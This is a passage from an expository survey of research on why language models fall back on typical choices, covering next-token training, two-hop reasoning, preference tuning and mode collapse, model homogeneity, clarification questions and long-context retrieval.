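Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. The writer of the harbour story decides early on that the ship will turn away, and so leaves one lamp dark. In the finished text, the lamps come before the ending, so a model trained on it can learn to infer the ending from the lamps without learning to choose the lamps to suit a planned ending. They predict that such a model will invent arbitrary conflicts and backstories and then force a resolution on them. They did not test this on real stories.

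*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simplified tasks with many right answers. In one, the model learns from examples about a set of parents, each with many children, and has to produce new triplets consisting of two siblings followed by their parent. The order resembles a pun, where the punchline comes last but the writer has to think of it first.

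The efficient method is to choose a parent before writing anything and then pick two of its children. With 100 children per parent, that requires learning 100 parent-child links for each family. But in next-token training, the model sees both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so the parent is easy to predict and the model never learns to choose it in advance. Instead, it has to learn which siblings can follow each first one, which means learning about 10,000 ordered pairs per family.

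Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Adding the teacherless objective to the ordinary one raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. Next-token models scored lower mostly because they repeated training examples. Smaller transformers improved much less or not at all with the same change, and on real news summaries it increased variety only slightly. If the argument is right, the gap will also shrink as training data grow. Next-token training is therefore a slow way to learn this kind of planning, which is a weaker claim than the one Bachmann and Nagarajan base on the star graph.

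### Facts learned in separate documents

Like the earlier question about a singer's mother, the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires two recalls, or *hops*. The spouse's name is the *bridge fact*, the unstated result that links them. When a model answers such a question about real people, it may simply remember the answer from its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using invented people.

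They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented couples and birthplaces, with 30 paraphrases of every question and answer. Each fact had its own training document. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 couples.

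All the models could recall the individual facts, and with written reasoning they answered most of the two-hop questions. Without it they scored no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss for two of the models, and in both it was about the same on the right answer as on a random answer from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the model failed because its layers held the facts in the wrong order. A forward pass can use the bridge fact only if the layers that supply it come before the layers that hold the next fact. The researchers put the facts in the right order by training Llama's lower layers on the marriages and a higher group of layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. Wrong order could not fully explain the failure anyway, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. Extra training to make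 the bridge fact appear in the middle of the network did not help either.

Putting the two facts in the same training document did help, although the model may then have learned a direct link from Russ to the city. Llama could also combine invented facts without any fine-tuning on them when the prompt listed them. In the harbour story, both lamps are in the text, so a lack of training on that pair of facts is a weaker explanation there than it is when the model has to recall both facts from memory.

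The models also had some success when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly without written reasoning. It knew about 65% of the real facts involved, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew the real one.

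Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. The internal state that produces the name may not help the model look up facts about Hay. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model outputs the name and then reads it back in. Scala appears in both roles all over the internet, which may be why real facts combine more easily, but Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference.

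### How much exposure silent composition needs

Experiments on small transformers give some support to the idea that a fact needs practice in the right role. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) builds on a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues of *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training examples. Wang and colleagues found that transformers can learn to combine two facts silently through grokking, but only if both facts had already appeared in other two-hop examples. According to Venuto and Venuto, later work found that a fact the network has seen only in isolation can serve as the first hop but not the second.

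Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer transformer on about 4,000 invented facts and excluded 5% of them from every two-hop example. Under ordinary training, accuracy on combinations of the excluded facts stayed near zero. They then trained the network on every fact in an additional format, in which a meaningless placeholder moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second hop. They added no layers or two-hop examples. After long training, the network also combined the excluded facts correctly.

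All parts of this recipe were necessary. When only the isolated facts appeared in the additional format, the network did not learn to combine them. When some of the isolated facts lacked that format, the network succeeded only partially. Without any two-hop examples, it failed on every kind of combination.

Wang and colleagues also closed the gap by changing the architecture. They used a transformer whose layers share weights, so a fact stored for one stage of the computation is available at the next. This partly supports the depth view, since it matters where in the stack a network can retrieve a fact.

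Yet networks sometimes find connections that no training text contains. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had each transformer memorise one large star graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The training examples covered every link and, for 75% of the arms, the first node that leads to a given end. For the remaining arms, the models often named the right first node, and in some graphs they did so every time. The paths were 6 to 10 links long, and the graphs had up to 50,000 nodes.

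Nodes on the same arm had moved close together in the network's internal vectors, even in models trained only on single links. This suggests that the network could pick the first node whose vector best matched the goal, using one comparison instead of ten lookups. The result contradicts the theorem's prediction of a uniform answer for every unseen pair. It also shows that connecting a long chain of facts need not take many steps. On the largest graphs, the method required training on each link in both directions. This may matter for the same reason as Venuto and Venuto's additional format, because every node then occurs as both a question and an answer.

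The order of training also matters. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the next step of a proof without written reasoning. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right next step from a wrong one. Their curriculum began with small lookaheads and raised the maximum each time the model reached 98% accuracy.

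With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 98% on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. The same model, trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computation, levelled off at about 45%, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, since the hardest problems had two branches. Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so it can't have followed 256 links one per layer. It must have found a more parallel method, perhaps like merging neighbouring swaps in the cup game, which covers 256 links in eight rounds.

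Progress slowed as training went on. Pythia-1.4B, from a family of open models that share the same pretraining data, spent about 42% of its computing budget on getting from a lookahead of 70 to 75. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to this slowdown and estimated how far each model could ever get:

| Model | Estimated maximum lookahead |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 235 |
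| Qwen3-0.6B, pretrained | 324 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, starting from random weights | 120 |

These maxima are extrapolations and apply to one training procedure, but the pattern is hard to explain by depth alone. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers but different estimates, and the two Qwen models have the same architecture but different pretraining. Size still matters, since the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, never got past a lookahead of 9.

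### Small models and artificial tasks

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards and were trained on artificial puzzles, so their failures may be weak evidence about a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet.

The artificial tasks are useful because researchers can say that training never taught a connection only if they know what the training data contained, and for a commercial model they don't. Balesni and colleagues point out that success with real facts may come from memory, while failure with invented ones may come from the way a few rounds of fine-tuning store them. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model when they tested it, so size alone did not prevent the failure. Frontier models have since become much better at combining real facts without writing out their reasoning.

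Researchers disagree about whether a failure on a simple task carries over to harder ones. Nagarajan and colleagues hold that it does, and that this makes minimal tasks valuable. Frydenlund's results suggest otherwise, because training on more complicated graphs made the simple one learnable. Ordinary text contains short and long chains of reasoning on many subjects, so it resembles Frydenlund's varied training more than the original star graph. Therefore, although the star graph is good evidence that next-token training can hide a connection, it is weak evidence that this happens in novels.

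These arguments also don't cover every stage of training. The Clever Hans cheat depends on giving the model the earlier part of the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has only its own earlier text, a case that Nagarajan and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

Some evidence suggests that practice on puzzles carries over to ordinary language. Huang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on their artificial proofs and then tested it on 14 reasoning benchmarks. The version trained with the curriculum did better than the version trained without it on 11 of them, by as much as 14 percentage points on one set of deduction problems. The differences on the other three were small enough to be chance. Each version was trained only once, so another run might give different figures.

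## The view that tuning on human preferences favours typical answers

The *base model*, the version that has only been pretrained, may already give the better choice a fair probability. Later tuning can lower that probability if it rewards familiar answers. In the depth and training-data explanations, by contrast, the model can't find the better choice.

*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that people who judge language models by chatbot prose are really judging the tuning. According to the essay, GPT-3 stories from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3 in programming. It adds that ChatGPT struggled to write a poem that didn't rhyme. One good sample proves that a model can write well, however many bad ones it produces, so a chatbot's output gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. That logic is sound,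 but it means that bad writing can never count against the claim, so support has to come from comparing models before and after tuning.

### How raters' taste for the familiar changes a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace models' tendency to give typical answers to the people who compare responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. Raters with these habits will sometimes prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses, which Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*.

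They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p₀(y|x),

plus a noise term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here u is the response's real merit, and p₀ is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The weight α measures how strongly raters favour typical text.

Preference tuning looks for the model π with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that appeared in the derivation of averaging from the log loss. Training therefore maximises

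Σᵧ π(y|x) [u(x, y) + α log p₀(y|x) − β log(π(y|x) / p₀(y|x))].

Collecting the terms in log p₀ turns this into a constant minus β times the distance between π and another distribution. The distance is smallest when the two are equal, so the best tuned model is

π(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^γ × exp(u(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several responses have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model then raises each original probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to one. Any positive α makes the power greater than one. With three equally good options, the probabilities change as follows:

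| Power γ | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

The power is 2 when α equals β. As the power grows, nearly all the probability moves to A, even though B and C are just as good. Researchers call this *mode collapse* because the most probable response is called the mode.

A better response can still gain from tuning if its advantage is large enough. For C's probability to rise relative to A's, C's merit must exceed A's by more than α ln(50/20), or about 0.92α.

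The formula does not by itself turn a well-fitted choice into an average one, because p₀ depends on the context. In the harbour story, a base model that has compared the two lamps gives the right ending a probability of 100%, which stays at 100% under any power. A base model that uses neither lamp gives ending X a probability of 74% in every story, and a power of 2 raises this to 89%. Sampling then produces the right ending more often across all stories (69%, up from 62%) but less often in the unusual ones (11%, down from 26%). Tuning does the most damage when the base model uses only part of the evidence. If it gives the right ending a probability of 40%, a power of 2 lowers that to 31%.

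To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

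However, equally correct responses aren't always equally good. A clearly organised response may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The data also support the direction of the bias better than its size, because 0.57 can't be put straight into the formula to get a power. The estimate uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response.

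### Which stage of training narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training, using the copies its developers released after each stage. They had each copy continue poems, converted every poem into an embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

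Each stage roughly halved the diversity, but the larger drop in points came before any rater had compared two responses, so the formula can't explain it. The range of examples used in instruction tuning probably matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Diversity fell steeply during instruction tuning when the examples came from just two teacher models, but the sharpest fall came during preference tuning when the examples came from many sources.

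They also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, to see whether the reasoning format was narrowing the answers. Accuracy fell and diversity did not recover, so the narrowing came from the models' weights. Some of it was an improvement, because on some tasks nearly all the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On other tasks, most of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike.

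### Why developers rarely train for distinctive writing

The formula covers a single bias in raters. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, gives a broader account in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Preference tuning balances many goals, such as helpfulness, clarity and honesty. Style has little influence on the result because it is harder to measure than most of these. Users also disagree about what good writing is, but developers tune for an average user, which removes the quirks that make up a writer's voice.

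Many raters earn a fixed amount per item, and good prose often takes longer to read, so they have a small financial reason to pass over a rich or complicated answer. Training also picks up easier signals, such as length and flattery. Developers want models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing takes a clear position.

Lambert adds that companies have little commercial reason to change this, since no developer will give up skill in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. GPT-4.5 reportedly wrote somewhat better than its contemporaries, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and expensive. Lambert thinks base models show that good writing is possible but are too unreliable to be great writers. This is an insider's judgement, not an experimental result. It also limits the claim that tuning merely hides a base model's ability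 to write well, because the base model needs further training of some kind before it can do so on request.

### How alike the models are

If many developers tune their models in similar ways, different models should give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses per model to each request. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

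For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. They instead compared pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

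In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the responses they could obtain from that study, and weaving in only 3.3%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether models give a narrower range of answers than people do or simply reflect them.

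In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, another for a chain of associated words, and the third for ten unrelated words. The main comparison uses seven of the models, each from a different developer. Originality measures how far an answer departs from the prompt or, in the third test, how unrelated its words are. Variability is the average distance between the answers of different people or different models.

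| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much like one another's. The gap between models and people narrowed to 0.708 against 0.850 when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, so part of it came from the form of the answers. They did not test base models, and the developers all train on overlapping internet text, so the result shows that models are more alike than people but not that preference tuning is the cause.

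*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the cause by comparing Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of tuning. The average distance between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning, and then only slightly, to 0.164, after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. So preference tuning made the content of these two models' responses more similar.

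How much models have converged over time depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

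Qiu and colleagues also found that embeddings of whole responses grew 10% closer between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched responses sentence by sentence, a method that agrees better with human judgements of meaning, the distance between models grew by 9.6%. Across their 25 measures, responses from the same model mostly became more similar, while those from different models mostly became less so. A person who asks one model the same question repeatedly may therefore see more repetition than before, even if switching to another model now brings more change.

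### Uniform prose that is unlike human prose

Tuned models do not write like the average person, according to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026). The study collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as when an asymmetry "bites". Most also put related words further apart and strung more nouns together, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator".

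To check whether the subject matter forced these choices, Clark and colleagues had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but loses the model's wording. Most of the unusual features became less common, so the same content could have been written more plainly. But translation makes almost any text plainer. The human samples were also only a rough match; the chats, for example, were compared with film subtitles. The researchers counted features that earlier research has linked to difficult reading, but did not test how well people understood the models' text.

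In the Olmo family, the rare sequences increased from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the model trained for reasoning. Typicality bias should have the opposite effect, making common wording even more common. Clark and colleagues suspect that the increase comes from pressure to keep the text short combined with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a correct result whether or not a reader can follow the text. They think human feedback is a less likely source because it has tended to reward longer responses.

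To test this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a constraint keeping it close to its original behaviour, the model used the shorter wording in more than 98% of cases where "that" was optional. It also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, but the effect carried over to only one of four unrelated kinds of wording. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but not that it did so in the frontier models. The trend can also reverse, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

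So a phrase can be rare in human writing and still be a model's usual wording. Preference tuning may explain why a model keeps repeating the same few ideas, but the wording seems to need a different explanation.

### What a change of prompt brings back

The clearest way to distinguish the tuning explanation from the other two is to change the prompt or sampling rule without giving the model more computing steps. If tuning has only lowered the probability of good alternatives, this change should bring them back. It shouldn't help if the model lacks the steps or never learned the connection.

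In principle, raising the sampling temperature seems the more direct remedy. A temperature of γ cancels a power of γ on the probabilities of equally good responses, so a temperature of 2 would turn 66/24/11 back into 50/30/20. In practice, programs apply temperature to each token rather than to whole responses, and a high temperature soon produces nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

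Changing the prompt has worked better. In *verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution it gives a typical distribution, which is closer to the spread in the training text.

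In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt. On the poem task, Tülu 3 after preference tuning kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with the method and 23.8% with the ordinary prompt. When the researchers asked for stories that began "Without a goodbye", three responses to the ordinary prompt were all about a woman called Elara who vanishes from a cold bed. With the method, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

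Having the model state probabilities may not be essential. Human judges rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for the ordinary prompt, 2.93 for a plain request for a list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, asking for a list helped little, and adding probabilities helped somewhat more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse.

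However, neither kind of list is a clean test of the tuning explanation, because the model writes the second joke with the first already in its context, which gives it extra forward passes and some text to react to. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this by asking for one metaphor at a time and changing only the wording of the request. They tried five new wordings on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. On one measure of how many independent ways the responses differ, this wording raised the score from 13.8 to 44.8. It also produced the shortest responses, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

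The number of ideas changed much less. The poet prompt reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses the researchers could classify. The effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Other attempts also only partly succeeded. Wenger and Kenett promised models $200 for the most creative answers, which raised variability on the unusual-uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but the models' proposals still clustered around digital technology.

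### Variety without fit

These experiments show that tuned models can produce more varied answers than they usually do, but not that they can pick the answer that fits a particular context. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the resulting distribution closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. This marginal distribution suits a request to name any state, but it wouldn't help someone who needed the state where a particular event took place. Similarly, when models played people deciding how much to give to a charity, verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the human one, but a realistic spread doesn't mean that each amount suits the donor.

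Testing fit requires changing the context and checking whether the probabilities change with it. In the harbour story, an experimenter could write two versions that differ only in whether the south lamp is burning, and measure the probability of each ending before the model writes anything. If the base model favours Y when the lamps differ and X when they agree, while the tuned model favours X in both versions, tuning has suppressed a choice that the model could make. If the base model gives X 74% in both versions, it did not use the lamps either, so tuning is not the cause.

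## The view that the deciding context is missing or goes unread

Sometimes a model gives the typical answer because the user never mentioned the fact that would decide the matter. At other times the fact is in the prompt, but the model fails to find it among thousands of other sentences. Both problems can produce the same output, but only the first is a reason to ask the user for more information.

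### A hundred words of instructions for ten thousand words of story

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), an essay for The New Yorker, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang describes art as the result of many choices. Writers choose nearly every word, so a 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 choices. A 100-word prompt contains about 100, and the program has to make the rest. Chiang says it can average what other writers have chosen, which produces the least interesting choices possible, or imitate one writer, which produces a derivative story.

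The count is deliberately rough, and it overstates how much a prompt leaves open, because each choice narrows the next. The model averages probabilities rather than contents, so it writes one story, not a blend of many. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, a blog post that defends Chiang, takes the average literally and says a model picks the word nearest to the midpoint of the words in the question. Attention does average vectors, using weights that depend on the context, but this differs from averaging writers' choices.

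Chiang's argument is stronger as a point about information. If a prompt contains nothing about the ending, the best prediction is the mixture of endings across all the stories that fit the prompt, for the same reason that a model averages over facts it fails to use. The model is not at fault in this case, just as a cook asked for a dinner recipe may suggest a dish with nuts if nobody has mentioned a nut allergy.

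When the deciding context is missing, the model could ask for it. Suppose the usual answer suits 80% of the people who send a certain request, and a wrong answer takes ten minutes to fix. If the model answers at once, users lose two minutes on average, so it's worth asking a question that takes them 30 seconds to answer. If the usual answer suits 98% of people, the average loss is only 12 seconds, and the model should just answer.

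Users can also add information by choosing among outputs. Chiang mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 and chose 20 for an exhibition. Picking one image in 5,000 adds a good deal of information that the prompts did not contain. Chiang doubts that companies want to sell a program that demands so much work from its users. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), an overview on Gwern's website, also credits intensive search and personalisation with turning mediocre output into good writing, and proposes training models to interview their users.

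### Whether models ask for what is missing

Incomplete questions are common even in tests that researchers use to compare models. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model that classed between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several such tests as underspecified. Models did worse on these questions, but improved when the researchers added the missing details without changing the expected answers. The researchers knew those answers when they rewrote the questions, so the improvement is an upper limit on what clearer questions would achieve.

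*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. How often they ask differs between models. In an experiment in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which point they could already have acted on a wrong guess.

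In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how incomplete instructions affect agents' work. They wrote 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions that left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for 20,160 runs in total. They scored every run against the complete version, including any rules the agent had not seen.

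| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished the tasks as often as with complete instructions, but they almost always broke a rule. A finished task can therefore look fine to someone who doesn't know the rules either. The violations don't measure carelessness, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has stated, and the tasks included tools that made the rules easy to break.

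Across the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. One likely reason is that a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, leaves no visible gap in the request.

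Training can help models ask more useful questions. The method in *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses simulated conversations that reveal missing details only on request, and it improved both the questions and the final answers. Users must also be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses questions about 500 incomplete software issues, counts a question as answerable only if it asks for information that is missing from the incomplete issue but present in the original.

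### How attention loses a fact

Attention can reach a fact anywhere earlier in the prompt, but the fact has to compete with everything else in the text.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse this competition. Let S be the score of the deciding fact, and Z₁ to Z_N the scores of N distractors. In the simplest version of their formula, the fact's share of the attention is

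e^S / (e^S + e^Z₁ + … + e^Z_N).

The fact can get half of the attention only if no distractor scores higher. Suppose the distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fact scores 3. A single distractor scores lower than the fact with probability 0.99865, so all N score lower with probability 0.99865^N. This probability is 87% for 100 distractors, 26% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000.

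A slightly better match makes up for a lot of extra text. If the fact scores 4, it has a 73% chance of outscoring all 10,000 distractors. The score needed for a given level of accuracy grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of distractors. The proof covers a single attention step with independent scores, while real models have many such steps, so Ghaffari and colleagues call it a stress test.

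N counts only the distractors whose scores might come close to the fact's, so the content of distractors matters as well as their number. In one experiment, researchers hid a fact in text from a novel, along with decoys that used the same phrasing but gave other values. GPT-4o found the fact less often as the text grew. *UNREAL* (2026) also provides evidence that content matters, since passages selected for their resemblance to the question did more harm than the same number of random ones.

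A fact's own attention score tends to be lower when it shares few words with the later text that depends on it. In the harbour story, a late sentence about the north lamp will easily match an early one that says "the north lamp was dark", but it may not match "the keeper on the north headland had run out of oil". Because attention draws only on earlier text, the keys for the sentence about the keeper can't reflect which details will matter in the last chapter. Unless those keys already encode a link to a dark lamp, a later query about lamps may give them little weight.

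### From "Lost in the Middle" to texts of a million characters

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. Other early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The question often shared words with the sentence, so a model could pass by matching them.

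*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the text that answers it. In one example, a long text mentions that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score by that length. Adding a sentence that repeated a word from the question without answering it made the task even harder.

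Small models still do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. A method that adjusts the model's position encoding to suit the question raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. This suggests that the model often had the knowledge it needed but failed to find the sentence.

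Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested larger models on texts of up to a million characters (more than 200,000 tokens). When they hid two linked facts in a list of unrelated ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length. The task was fairly easy because the other facts had little in common with the linked pair.

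They also added a second sentence to the brandade task, saying that the dish contains fish, and asked models to cite every line they relied on. GPT-5 cited the sentence about the character 95.1% of the time and the one about the food 98.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them 64.6% and 21.4% of the time, respectively. The 21.4% doesn't prove that Claude missed the sentence about the food, because a model that learned what brandade is in training could answer without that sentence.

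Another version removes this doubt by contradicting common knowledge. In one story, for example, falafel contains minced lamb, so a vegan character can't eat it. A model that relies on what falafel usually contains makes an average choice in the strict sense. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most of these questions correctly, and GLM-5.2, an open model, dropped only from 79% to 72%. GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models declined more sharply. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%, but it had done badly even when the text agreed with common knowledge.

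### Finding one fact and combining several

A choice that depends on several facts is harder even if each fact is easy to find. If a model needs four facts and finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four only 66% of the time. The same problem affects search programs that select passages for a model to read. Banerjee and colleagues tested one on 609 news articles, using questions that each required two to four facts. The ten passages it ranked highest contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

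After a model finds the facts, it must still combine them. Some recent tests suggest that this is harder for current models than handling long texts. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of linked items in very long texts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% on texts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 71% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. But even the shortest of these texts is long, so the test doesn't show how well the models would do with the facts alone.

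*LEAPS* (2026) separates these abilities by testing pattern learning and state tracking, which means following something that changes through the text, like the cups. The study tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at lengths from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models with similar scores on recall tests differed on these tasks. Tuned models often did worse than their base models, so later training may also weaken the use of long texts.

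### Moving the fact next to the decision

An experimenter can tell these faults apart by moving the deciding facts. In the harbour story, the two sentences about the lamps would move from chapters one and nine to just before the last chapter. If the ending is now right, the model could compare the lamps but had not found the sentences about them. If it's still wrong, the next step is to remove the rest of the story.

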